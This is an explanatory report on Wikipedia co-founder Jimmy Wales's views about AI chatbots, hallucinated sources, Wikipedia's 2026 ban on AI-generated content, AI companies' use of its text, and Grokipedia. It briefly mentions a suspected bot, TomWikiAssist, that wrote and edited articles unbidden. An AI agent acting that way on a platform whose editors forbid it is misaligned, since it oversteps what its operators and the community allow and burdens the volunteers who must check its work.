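# Jimmy Wales on AI chatbots, misinformation, open knowledge and AI regulation

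## Jimmy Wales's work and views on trust and misinformation

Jimmy Wales (born 1966) is an American and British internet entrepreneur who co-founded Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia, and is still its best-known public spokesperson. Reporters ask Wales about artificial intelligence partly because AI companies use Wikipedia's articles to build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Reporters also ask him because he has worked since 2001 on how readers can decide whether to believe text from an unfamiliar author, a question that everyone who uses chatbots now faces.

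Wales studied finance and in 1994 took a job at Chicago Options Associates, a futures and options trading firm. In 1996 he and two partners founded Bomis, a web portal whose most successful content was adult material. Bomis paid for Wales's first attempt at an encyclopedia, Nupedia, which opened in March 2000 with Larry Sanger, then a doctoral student in philosophy, as editor-in-chief. Volunteers with expert knowledge would write the articles, and academics would review them.

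Nupedia stalled, and in a 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jimmy Wales*) Wales described its seven-stage review as slow and not very effective. One of the first articles to pass was taken down within days because readers noticed plagiarism. Wales also tried to write a short biography of the economist Robert Merton, whose work he knew from graduate school, but gave up at the thought of eminent finance professors marking his draft. Wikipedia began on 15 January 2001 as a side project that anyone could edit immediately. By Wales's account, it got more done in two weeks than Nupedia had in almost two years. Sanger left in 2002, and the two have since disputed whether Sanger counts as a co-founder.

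Two influences from this period recur in Wales's later views. One is the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is spread among millions of people, so no central planner could gather it. The other is the open-source software movement, whose programmers publish their code for others to copy and improve. Wales said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that shared code made collaboration easier because nobody had to work out how to reward each contributor. He said an encyclopedia seemed an obvious next step, since most people already agree on what an article about the Eiffel Tower should contain.

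Wales chaired the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia and raises money for it, from 2003 to 2006, and still sits on its board. Unpaid volunteer editors, not the Foundation, write and check the articles and set the content rules. Wales has influence among these editors but no authority over them. In November 2025, for example, he objected to the article "Gaza genocide", which described the genocide as a fact, and proposed that it open by saying that governments and legal bodies had both used and rejected the term. Editors criticised the proposal. One, quoted in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026), told Wales to "show your homework" and added that he "is just an editor".

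### How a claim gets into Wikipedia and stays there

Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires that readers be able to check a claim against a reliable, published source. An editor who wants to add that a bridge opened in 1932 needs a source such as a newspaper report or a book, and cites it in a footnote. On most pages the change appears as soon as the editor saves it, without anyone's approval, although administrators restrict editing on some heavily disputed ones. The software keeps every earlier version in a public history, with the account name and time of each change, so anyone can see who added the date and restore the older text in a click or two.

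Most of the checking therefore happens after publication. In an August 2026 interview with Thoma, *Jimmy Wales* (2026), Wales explained that when someone adds an unsourced sentence, other editors ask where it comes from. They revert it if it proves false, and they can ban someone who keeps adding such material. Editors who disagree discuss the matter on the article's public talk page. They sometimes hold straw polls there, but call them "not-votes" because the outcome is supposed to depend on who has the better argument under Wikipedia's policies. If a dispute remains unresolved, editors can place a notice above the article, such as one saying that its neutrality is in question. Wales has joked for years that newspapers should print similar warnings when a newsroom has fought over a story.

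Much of the argument is about the sources themselves. In *Wikipedia, Ref-Working, and the Battle Over Reality* (2025), by DiResta, Wales and Patja, Wales said that editors consider, among other things, what a publication does after it gets something wrong. Editors can also "deprecate" a source, meaning they prefer a better one where it exists, as they did with MailOnline, the website of the British tabloid the Daily Mail. An article on lung cancer, for example, should not rely on a tabloid's headline about a new cure.

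To get an article, a subject must be notable, which means that independent sources have covered it enough. Wales dislikes the word because it sounds like a judgment of a person's worth. His usual example is his mother, a schoolteacher and later a pharmacist. She matters a great deal to him, but nobody could write a responsible biography of her from published material. Editors take particular care with people known for a single event, such as the victims of a famous murderer, because a mistake about a living person can do real damage.

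Wikipedia's rule on tone and balance is the neutral point of view, which requires articles to represent the views found in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. The article on the Moon, for example, does not give the idea that it is made of cheese equal weight with the fact that it is made of rock. Where a serious disagreement exists, the article should describe it. Wales has praised editors' handling of the barrier that Israel built in the West Bank, which one side calls a wall and the other a security fence. The editors explained who uses which name and why.

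Wikipedia's text carries a free copyright licence, which lets anyone, including AI companies, reuse it, even commercially, on conditions such as giving credit. Fairly few people maintain the articles. Wales told Thoma that Wikipedia had roughly 60,000 to 80,000 regular editors worldwide, and that about 5,000 of them did most of the work.

### *The Seven Rules of Trust*

Wales turned this history into general advice in *The Seven Rules of Trust*, a book written with the journalist Dan Gardner and published in October 2025. It starts from a decline. In figures from the book that ProMarket quotes, half of Americans in 2001 said they could count on the federal government to act rightly at least most of the time, and 16 percent said so in 2023. Over the same years the share with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the news media fell from 53 to 32 percent. Wales wants the United States to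 treat this as a national emergency, according to Axios' *Wikipedia founder says trust is broken* (2026). The rules are his answer to what one person or one organisation can do about it:

1. Make it personal: people win and lose trust one to one, however large the organisation.
2. Be positive about people: most of them want to connect and work together.
3. Create a clear purpose that everyone involved shares.
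4. Be trusting, because giving trust is the way to get it.
5. Be civil.
6. Be independent: keep to the mission and stay out of other people's disputes.
7. Be transparent.

Wales's argument starts from a practical definition of trust. In his book's first chapter, which the bookseller AbeBooks reprints in part, he says that we trust a particular person to do a particular thing, so someone we would trust with our house keys may be no help with a broken car. He borrows a triangle from Frances Frei of Harvard Business School to describe how people judge whether they can rely on someone. They look for authenticity (do words and actions match?), empathy (does this person care how I fare?) and logic, by which Frei means the ability to deliver.

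The next step is reciprocity. Wales said in the podcast episode *The Rise and Fall of Trust* that a person who sees that someone trusts them is "very likely to reciprocate", so whoever trusts first can start a cycle. His book *The Seven Rules of Trust* explains Wikipedia this way. According to Penguin Random House's page for the book, strangers on the internet had to trust one another not to be abusive or wreck each other's work before the public could trust the encyclopedia. Their cooperation then produced an encyclopedia with sources and a public record, which gave outsiders a reason to rely on it. Wales told Awesome at Your Job's *Wikipedia's Jimmy Wales Shares the Seven Rules of Trust* that in the early days he assumed he would have to appoint an editor-in-chief for subjects such as American history, but found that the community was already watching over itself.

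Independence and transparency protect trust once it exists. Wales points to research showing that when a newspaper endorses a political candidate, it loses trust among readers who disagree and also among those who agree, who start to wonder whether the news is slanted to help their side. Wikipedia's money comes from millions of donors who give about $10 on average, and Wales says they would be furious if it took part in censorship. When Turkey blocked the site for almost three years, the Foundation refused to hide the pages the government disliked, and it won in court.

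The contrast between Nupedia and Wikipedia is the best evidence for these claims. It is suggestive, but the two differed in more than trust. Wikipedia was also faster, easier to use and more fun. Trusting a stranger also carries little risk when anyone can undo the stranger's edits, whereas a hospital or a bank cannot reverse a bad decision with a click. Wendy Grossman, in her netwars review *The Seven Rules of Trust*, found the account "rosy" because a founder may not be well placed to notice how often established editors drive newcomers away while guarding a favourite article.

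### Misinformation, with and without AI

Wales thinks a website's design strongly affects how far a falsehood spreads. Social networks commonly rank posts by the reactions they attract. In 2023 he gave the hypothetical example of a grandmother on Facebook who posts kind remarks and gets no response, and a racist uncle whose posts provoke the whole family into telling him to shut up. The algorithm counts the family's replies as engagement and shows the uncle's posts to more people. Under such a system, repetition also increases reach, since every extra account adds posts and reactions.

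Wikipedia has one article on each subject, and the hundredth account to demand a change adds no new evidence. Wales told DiResta and colleagues in December 2025 that someone could set 10,000 bots to repeat a claim and "that's going to get you nowhere in Wikipedia". Unfamiliar accounts that all say the same thing are more likely to be blocked. Wales also recalled a Russian magazine editor who boasted, some years before the war in Ukraine, that he could get whatever he liked into Wikipedia by paying a few editors a hundred dollars each. Wales doubted it, because other editors would ask the paid ones for a source. The magazine was easier to manipulate, because its editor could print anything and the government could put pressure on him.

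This argument is good against flooding but weaker against a few patient people who learn the rules and cite respectable-looking material. Wales accepts that "sock-puppeting", in which one person runs several accounts, happens on a small scale, and says Wikipedia looks for patterns in the internet addresses behind accounts. He believes the culprits are usually lone trolls and seldom governments. His evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. For example, he asked a Ukrainian journalist to read Russian Wikipedia's coverage of the war, and she found it better than she had feared.

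Language models add a different problem, hallucination, which is false output presented as fact, including references to sources that do not exist. In 2023, after ChatGPT gave him made-up quotations, Wales expected "a lot of shakeout" from the ease of producing plausible falsehoods. By August 2026 he was telling Thoma that error rates rise as a topic becomes more obscure, and that the believable mistakes are the dangerous ones. Nobody would believe that Taylor Swift was the first person on Mars, but a reader could easily miss a wrong name for one of her relatives or an album that never existed.

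That interview's headline attributes to Wales the line "AI can generate answers. It still can't earn trust". His reasons follow from the book. A chatbot that often invents things fails on the ability to deliver, however fluent it is. Wales also objected to the lack of transparency in Elon Musk's AI-based alternative to Wikipedia, because outsiders do not know what data the model learned from or what instructions it received. But Wales defines trust as a judgment about reliability for a given task, so his view should soften, at least for some uses, if models make fewer errors and their makers disclose more. He already uses AI extensively, including for hobby programming, and finds that it makes him a more active learner.

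Wales is wary of speech laws, and when people themselves post falsehoods, he prefers that other users correct the posts openly. He was not especially unhappy when Facebook ended its fact-checking programme. He thought the professional fact-checkers mostly did good work, but that the process was too top-down and opaque for the public to trust. He likes Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, and writes notes himself. Users there propose corrections to posts, and a correction appears only if people who normally disagree with each other rate it helpful.

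Wales has also tried to build a social network on his own principles. Trust Café ranks posts by the judgments of its most trusted members and ignores how much reaction a post provokes. It began in October 2019 as WT:Social and drew 400,000 registrations in its first couple of months. Growth then nearly stopped, and the count was about 509,000 in November 2022. Registrations also overstate activity. In April 2023, when a member complained that the site was silent, Wales replied that people were moving to its new software, which became Trust Café. He described Trust Café to Big Think as a pilot with "just a few people working on it" that he had not promoted heavily.

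The trial was too small to show that the idea fails, but Wales has not yet shown that it works outside an encyclopedia. The third rule may be what is missing. Wikipedia's editors share a task and can settle many disputes by checking a source, while people join a social network for many different reasons. netwars similarly argues that politics has no common mission for the rules to serve.

### When the sources are wrong

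A process that relies on sources inherits their mistakes and bias. Critics on the American right, including Musk, say that Wikipedia leans left because the outlets it accepts do. In *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, written for a conservative media-watch site, Olohan (2025) accuses Wikipedia of an "effective blacklist of right-leaning outlets".

Wales concedes part of this, saying in 2023 that "we know the media is deeply flawed". He has also described how an error in Wikipedia can be copied into a publication that then appears to support it. A vandal once wrote in Wikipedia that Wales enjoyed playing chess with friends, and *Biography Magazine* repeated the detail in a profile. Editors had already removed the claim from Wikipedia, but anyone could now have restored it and cited the magazine, so Wales alerted other editors to prevent that.

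Wales concedes less on political slant. He says editors would be "intellectually irresponsible" not to judge sources, and that ranking a medical journal above a social media influencer is not bias. He told DiResta and colleagues that many newer outlets are of low quality and that these tend to be right-wing, and he urged wealthy conservatives who dislike the state of the culture to pay for better journalism. He added that editors must take great care not to cherry-pick. His defense answers the complaint that Wikipedia judges sources at all, but it would take a systematic comparison to establish whether editors judge left-wing and right-wing outlets by the same standard.

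Wales worries more about sources disappearing, a problem for which he has no solution. He says that in his home town of Huntsville, Alabama, it is easier to write the history of 1980 than of 2020, because the local newspaper barely exists now.

Wales says fake news sites did not trouble Wikipedia much before language models, because its editors constantly argue about sources. He gives the example of a viral report that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. An experienced editor would doubt it because popes do not usually endorse candidates, then click around the website and find only four pages. Wales accepts that this check is becoming less useful now that software can fill an entire news site with plausible articles. He still thinks it would be hard to fool English speakers about English-language media, or Germans about German media. But he says he would not know which Thai newspapers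 are serious, or whether a given one was old or new.

Wales's answer is "more diligence on our part", but that takes volunteers' time, and a forger with a language model can now produce pages far faster than a volunteer can check them. The defence he describes also depends on editors who know the local press, so it is likely to be weakest for countries and languages with few such editors.

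## Whether chatbots can write or help to edit Wikipedia

Chatbots also let anyone paste a finished-looking article into Wikipedia. Since 2023, interviewers have asked Wales whether the encyclopedia should accept such articles, and he has consistently said the technology is not good enough. He is more hopeful about software that finds problems for people to fix, and one suggestion of that kind led to a dispute with volunteer editors in 2025.

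### Wales's verdict from 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Wales told London's Evening Standard that Wikipedia was "still a way away" from asking it for an entry on the Empire State Building, though "certainly closer than I would have thought two years ago". According to a report on the interview by the technology news site New Atlas, he estimated that tripling the number of entries with AI would add no more than £1,000 a year to Wikipedia's running costs. But he worried that AI would invent facts and reinforce the biases that Wikipedia already has. He cited ChatGPT's false claim that no plane had ever crashed into the Empire State Building, which it reversed in a later answer that named a B-25 bomber. The Decoder's *Wikipedia isn't yet ready to rely on AI for its text* calls the second answer wrong too, but a B-25 did hit the building in 1945.

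By November 2023 Wales was harsher, calling an article written with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, "terrible". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Wikipedia writing is "terrible" and a "mess"* quotes him as saying that GPT-4 left a lot out, got things wrong "in a plausible way" and made up sources.

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Wales said Wikipedia would "not consider for a second today" letting an AI write its articles. He expects chatbots to do worst on niche subjects, where Wikipedia relies on people he calls "obsessives", who know a small field thoroughly, according to Gizmodo's *An Unbothered Jimmy Wales Calls Grokipedia a 'Cartoon Imitation' of Wikipedia*. That June he told the news agency AFP that newer models hallucinated less but that the problem was still "very, very bad". Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, also quotes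 him as saying AI could not edit directly "because you can't really trust it enough".

So Wales's language became firmer while the models, by his own account, improved. He has left room to change his mind: he said "today" in New Delhi and told Thoma that the error rate is "still too high" for final authorship. But he has never said what rate would be low enough, and "very, very bad" could describe one false sentence in ten or one in five hundred. An encyclopedia might reasonably reject both. Wikipedia's information page on large language models, where editors explain their rules, calls it "a huge problem" if even a tenth of a text is false.

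### Why plausible errors are expensive

Pasting a sentence from a chatbot into an article takes almost no time, but checking it can take an editor much longer. If the sentence says that a bridge opened in 2932, any reader can see the mistake and remove it in seconds. If it says 1934 and cites a real history of the town, an editor who wants to check it has to find the book, perhaps through a library, and look up the page. If the date is not there, the editor has to search the rest of the book before concluding that the source does not support it. Even then, the editor does not know when the bridge opened, and 1934 may be right.

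A footnote to a book that does not exist can be quicker to expose, but it also wastes editors' time. Wales told Thoma about a newcomer to German Wikipedia who added references with faulty ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Other editors first took these for typing errors and later realised that the books did not exist. The newcomer had used an AI tool without knowing that it could invent references, and apologised. Editors did not ban the newcomer, because the mistake was made in good faith. Such mistakes are harder to police than vandalism, because the people who make them often think they are helping.

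### Wiki Education's check of 178 articles

The best numbers on this come from Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students and others to edit and brings in about 19 percent of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes how chief technology officer Sage Ross ran the 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 articles, or about 6 percent. None of them dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the share flagged rose each term after that. In summer 2025, about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

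The staff expected to find invented references, but only 7 percent of the 178 flagged articles, about a dozen, had any. The others cited real and relevant publications. However, more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that they attributed information to a source that did not contain it. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. The staff probably spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the participants had spent writing them. They moved some articles back to draft pages, cut others down to a few reliable lines and proposed some for deletion.

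These findings partly support what Wales said in November 2023. The errors were plausible, and most of the edits that Wiki Education reverted had looked acceptable at a quick reading. But made-up sources, which he and many others stressed, were the smaller problem. Software that checks whether a source exists, by looking up its ISBN or testing its web address, would have passed most of these articles.

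The staff did not check a matching set of unflagged articles in the same way, so nobody knows how often students who write their own text also misreport a source. The 178 articles also include only AI text that Pangram could recognise. A careful editor who checked and rewrote a chatbot's draft might have escaped notice, so the sample may lean towards the worst uses of chatbots. Pangram seems to raise few false alarms on ordinary prose. When researchers ran it on student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release, it classed all of them as human. Wiki Education has no good way to tell how much AI text Pangram misses.

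The articles date from mid-2025 or earlier, so older models wrote them. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a July update, reports that chatbots' claims are still "frequently" absent from the cited source, but gives no new failure rate. The share of its students' work that Pangram flags has fallen to just above 10 percent from a peak in spring 2025. Wiki Education credits its training and warning emails for that fall, which reflects students' behavior rather than the models' accuracy. Gizmodo supported Wales's remarks in New Delhi with an OpenAI finding that its models hallucinated in up to 79 percent of cases in some tests. That figure is a worst case from 2025 and measures false answers, whereas Wikipedia's main problem is footnotes that do not support the text. Testing Wales's verdict of June 2026 would require giving current models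 a set of obscure topics, letting them search for sources, and counting how many of the resulting footnotes support their sentences.

### Tasks Wales would give to AI

Wales has suggested several ways for software to flag problems and leave people to decide what to do. In spring 2023 he proposed having a model compare Wikipedia articles and list contradictions between them. He said a person can do this only by reading two articles side by side, while an automated search could produce "hundreds of examples" for editors to look into. He also thought AI could find subjects that Wikipedia does not cover. He has since suggested using it to find dead links, footnotes whose web pages have disappeared. In June 2026 he told AFP that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

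In *Elon Musk?*, a BBC Science Focus interview from around the end of 2025, Wales also imagined an AI that constantly reads through Wikipedia and reports patterns of bias. It might show, for instance, that articles on women who won the Nobel prize in economics tend to mention their families while articles on the men do not. No single article would look wrong, so an editor reading one at a time could easily miss the pattern.

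Errors do less damage in this kind of work. If a model wrongly flags a contradiction, an editor loses a few minutes and readers never see the mistake. But a list of hundreds of supposed contradictions is little use if most of them are wrong. Wikipedia has used machine learning for a similar job since 2010, when an anti-vandalism program called ClueBot NG began using a neural network to pick out bad edits.

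Students in seven of Wiki Education's autumn 2025 classes tried some of these uses. They filled in an anonymous survey when they used an AI tool, and called the tool helpful in 87 percent of the 102 responses. They liked it for spotting gaps in articles and finding sources, and none reported using it to draft text. The survey was informal and measured satisfaction, not how many of the suggestions were correct.

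Checking whether a source supports the sentence that cites it would help most with Wiki Education's own problem. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had already built a model called Side that reviews Wikipedia's references, alerts editors to doubtful ones and suggests replacements. In July 2026 Wiki Education was still looking for a way to do such checks across Wikipedia.

### The 2025 dispute over rejected drafts

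New editors often submit a draft article for review before it appears in the encyclopedia. In July 2025 Wales used his talk page, the public page where other editors can write to him, to discuss a draft that reviewers had turned down twice. After the first rejection, several years earlier, somebody had tried to improve the draft and then received the same form letter. Reviewers send these letters with a helper program called AFCH.

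The dispute became public through 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI*. A commenter on the discussion site Lemmy, brucethemoose, copied passages from the report. In them, Wales complained that the letter "might as well be 'Computer says no'". He could not tell what was wrong with the draft either, so he gave the page to ChatGPT and asked for advice. He thought the result was "pretty good". He proposed that AFCH might send an AI-written note with specific advice instead of the standard text. He conceded that a personal reply from a reviewer would be better, but volunteers with a long queue do not have time to write one.

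Editors found mistakes in the advice. ChatGPT had recommended citing a source that was not in the draft. (The summary in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025) refers to "non-existent sources", a more serious charge.) It had also recommended relying on Harvard Business School press releases, which Wikipedia does not count as independent and which cannot help to show that a subject is notable. And it had mixed up notability, verifiability and the rule on how much space to give minority views. A newcomer who followed this advice could have done more work and still had the draft rejected a third time.

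One editor argued that advice that was wrong even 5 percent of the time would teach newcomers "a skewed version of our policies", which they might then pass on elsewhere. Others objected in principle that automated guidance would undermine an encyclopedia that depends on people working together, and 404 Media's headline quotes the phrase "Antithesis of Wikipedia". Wikipedia's information page also discourages AI-written comments, on the grounds that a comment that does not represent a person's own thoughts is no use in a discussion.

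The mistakes Wales overlooked are good evidence against sending beginners a general chatbot's unreviewed advice, because a first-time editor was unlikely to notice what Wikipedia's co-founder had missed. They are weaker evidence against the idea of specific feedback, because Wales, by his own account, supplied the draft and a request for advice without mentioning the policies. A Slashdot reader, allo, suggested putting the policy documents into the prompt or letting the program look them up. The Wiki Education survey gives this some support, because students found AI useful for checking a draft against a list of requirements when they supplied both.

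Even with the policies, ChatGPT would have had to guess why the draft was rejected, because the form letter did not give the reviewer's specific reason. A better design might have the reviewer choose the specific fault and approve the note before it goes out, though checking each note would take up some of the time saved for volunteers. Wales tried only one draft with one chatbot. A proper trial would use many rejected drafts, give the model the policies, and have experienced reviewers compare its notes with the existing form letters, which contain little advice but few errors.

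Wales had identified a real problem with the letters. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, lists a discussion that editors opened on 26 July about better ways to answer well-meaning people whose drafts need revision.

The editors were already wary. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began testing "Simple Article Summaries", short AI-written versions of articles for readers. One editor called the project a "ghastly idea", and the Foundation paused it the same month. Wales also rejected the summaries. Unlike a list of possible contradictions, they would have shown the public text written by a model.

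### What the editors decided

Each language edition of Wikipedia sets its own rules. English Wikipedia's first guideline on AI-written articles took effect on 24 November 2025. It said that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover AI text added to existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder.

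German Wikipedia went further in February 2026, when almost two-thirds of participants backed a broad ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. English Wikipedia followed on 20 March by a vote of 40 to 2, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Lebleu, who proposed the new rule and edits as Chaotic Enby, told 404 Media that "cautious optimism" had turned to "genuine worry" as reports of AI-related problems overwhelmed the volunteers. Earlier in March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), Lebleu says an AI agent can "run wild 24 hours per day".

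Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits their use to generate or rewrite article content. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, describe the two exceptions as small:

- Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing, such as corrections to spelling and punctuation. They must review the changes, and the model must not add content.
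- Editors may use a model to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under a separate set of rules.

The ban still permits most of Wales's helper tasks. The information page allows editors to use a model to find repetition in a long article or discrepancies between a summary box and the main text. His AI-written notes to newcomers would fit the guidance less well, because the page advises against generated comments.

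The information page also shifts some of the work of checking back to the person who adds the text. Once it is clear, or nearly clear, that a model wrote a passage, editors may remove it without finding a specific false sentence, and anyone who wants it back must show that it complies with the rules. It is hard to know who or what wrote a passage, and because some people write like chatbots, the guideline requires more than stylistic signs before anyone imposes sanctions. Since September 2026, the editing software on English Wikipedia has also warned people who paste text containing hidden traces of a chatbot, but the warning will not appear if someone retypes the text.

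Wales and the editors agree on the result, for partly different reasons. He told Thoma that AI use is hard to detect and that "what matters is the quality of the work". On that view, a model that cited its sources accurately would remove the main objection. Similarly, when Pangram flags a passage, Wiki Education lets the participant restore it after quoting the supporting text for every claim. But Barkeep49, an influential editor who welcomed the March rule, told Adair that it is important to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans". Better models would not meet that objection. The ban was still in force in October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) described the ban's purpose as protecting a "purely human-written corpus".

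## AI companies' use of Wikipedia, and Elon Musk's Grokipedia

Wikipedia's editors can keep AI-generated text out of their articles, but they have little control over how AI companies use those articles, because the free licence lets anyone copy them. Wales is happy with that. His main complaint is that the companies leave Wikipedia's donors to pay for the servers. Since October 2025 he has also had to defend Wikipedia against Grokipedia, a rival that Elon Musk built partly from Wikipedia's text.

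### What the free licence requires

Wikipedia uses the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. Anyone who republishes an article must credit it, link to the licence and say whether they have changed anything. Under the ShareAlike condition, anyone who publishes an adapted version must put it under the same licence, so a company cannot improve the text and then forbid others to copy the improvements.

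These conditions bind only people who need the copyright owner's permission. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges decide what qualifies by weighing factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. European Union law has exceptions for text and data mining. A company that can rely on an exception does not need the licence and can ignore its terms. Whether an exception applies depends a lot on what the company does with the text.

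To train a model, a company copies Wikipedia and repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical settings so that it gets better at predicting the text. The finished model does not normally store articles as documents, although it may have memorised passages that it can reproduce. Creative Commons (2025), the non-profit that publishes the licences, says that copyright law often permits training, which leaves the licence conditions with "limited application". Even where permission is necessary, according to its guidance, the credit and ShareAlike conditions take effect only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation. A developer who wants to give credit anyway can link to the training dataset. Crediting the particular articles behind an answer is much harder, as *Attribution and AI Outputs* (Creative Commons, 2026) explains, and developers may know only the web address where they found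 a text.

Fetching pages live is a different process, called retrieval-augmented generation. If someone asks a chatbot when the Forth Bridge opened, for example, the software searches the web, copies passages from the pages it finds into the prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. The company knows which pages it used, so it can easily link to them.

The licence applies most clearly to republishing, where a company puts a Wikipedia article on its own website, with or without changes.

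American courts have yet to settle how copyright applies to the first two uses. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) reports more than 50 US lawsuits over AI training by January 2026. One of the most important combines claims by The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies say their models learn from the works without reproducing them, while the publishers call this unlicensed copying that produces competing products. In September 2026 the US government sided with OpenAI on training in a brief that is only advisory, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

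The Wikimedia Foundation submitted its own brief on 29 October 2026, supporting neither side. According to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026), the Foundation argued that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. It also argued that scraping a page is not in itself a "use" under copyright law, so the outcome would depend on what the company did with the copy.

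The Foundation has an interest on both sides. The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes a Foundation blog post saying that a very narrow reading of fair use could hold back tools that help Wikipedia. But blanket permission could lead to a more closed web, with fewer sources for editors to cite. Wales similarly worries about local newspapers disappearing.

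Judge Sidney Stein accepted the brief and 55 others on 6 November. He had not ruled on fair use five days later, when Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. If he adopts the Foundation's view, OpenAI could train on Wikipedia without crediting anyone, but ChatGPT would have to follow the licence when it fetched an article and reproduced its text. The licence requirement may matter more for Wikipedia, because a visible link gives a chatbot's users a way to reach the site.

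### Who should pay for the crawlers

Wales told the Associated Press in January 2026 that he was glad AI models train on Wikipedia, because people curate it. He said he would not want to use an AI trained only on X, Musk's social network, because it would be very angry. But he thinks AI companies should "pay their fair share". In June he told AFP that "hammering us with millions of requests costs real money" (*Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, 2026).

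This argument holds even if copyright law allows training as fair use, because someone still has to pay for the machines that answer crawlers, which are programs that automatically request and copy web pages. Crawlers also cost more per page than people do. Readers tend to want the same popular articles, so the Foundation keeps copies of those on servers close to them. Crawlers request everything, including pages that almost nobody reads, which the Foundation has to send from its main data centres. In April 2025 the Foundation said that bots made about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. The bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by half since January 2024, and it blamed automated programs for most of the increase.

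The Foundation sells a service called Wikimedia Enterprise to companies that need a lot of data. The content is free to copy, and customers pay for its delivery. According to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*, they get the data faster and in larger volumes than they could by scraping web pages. A student or a small company can still download all of Wikipedia's text for free.

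Google was an early customer of Wikimedia Enterprise, in 2022. On Wikipedia's 25th birthday, 15 January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller companies. The Associated Press story *Wikipedia inks AI deals with Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity* (via LexisNexis) said that data collection by AI developers had raised the question of who ultimately pays for the AI boom. The deals only partly answer that question, because the parties did not disclose the financial terms and outsiders cannot compare the payments with the cost of serving each company.

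Wales also sees a danger in too much of this money. In 2023 he said he did not want Wikipedia to be "beholden to five tech companies", and Enterprise's customers now include four of the world's largest. Before the latest deals, these companies had little financial hold over the Foundation, but they also seem to have contributed very little. In the year to June 2024, Enterprise brought in about $3.4 million of the Foundation's $185 million in revenue, or less than 2 percent. If the companies start to pay much more, the Foundation could protect its independence by treating the money as reimbursement for server costs and continuing to fund everything else from small donations.

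The Foundation has little bargaining power while companies can get the same text free, so it has begun to make careless crawling harder. Hsu (2026) reports in *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* that it is limiting how fast certain scrapers can copy. Wales said in June 2026 that Wikipedia was starting to block crawlers that behave rudely and would see how it went. But a crawler can disguise itself as an ordinary browser, and strict blocking could also block readers and researchers.

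### Fewer human visits

Chatbots and search engines increasingly answer questions with facts from Wikipedia, so users may never open the article. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views in recent months were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. It noticed the decline after improving its bot detection and finding that some of an apparent surge in readers, mostly from Brazil, was software built to avoid detection. The Foundation attributed the decline to generative AI and to people looking for information on social media.

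Wales called the 8 percent fall significant but not catastrophic in June 2026, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Wikipedia is still among the ten most visited websites in the world. Because it depends on donations, it doesn't directly lose income with each missing reader, as a newspaper that sells advertising would, and it saves a little on servers.

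The indirect losses could be larger. The Foundation asks for money in banners above its articles, and people who never open an article do not see them. Many editors start as readers who notice a mistake and fix it. The Foundation warned in October 2025 that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. Only about 5,000 people do most of the editing, so even a modest drop in recruits could do harm, and readers might not notice the effect on articles for years.

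The damage depends partly on which visits Wikipedia has lost. Someone who opened the site for two seconds to check an actor's age probably wouldn't have donated or edited, so losing those visits may reduce the number of new donors and editors by much less than 8 percent. Wikipedia also has other ways to find volunteers, such as Wiki Education's courses. But quick visits may be how people form the habit of using Wikipedia.

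Wales's description is reasonable for a single fall of 8 percent. If human visits fell that much every year, Wikipedia would lose about a third of them in five years, and the description would be hard to defend. The figure he was discussing in June 2026 also dated from the previous autumn, so it doesn't cover the months since. The numbers of new donors and new editors would test his view better than page views do.

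### How Musk's company built Grokipedia

Musk spoke fondly of Wikipedia in 2021, but a year later he said it was losing its objectivity. In December 2024 he urged people to stop donating to "Wokepedia". His AI company, xAI, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative, and he promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth".

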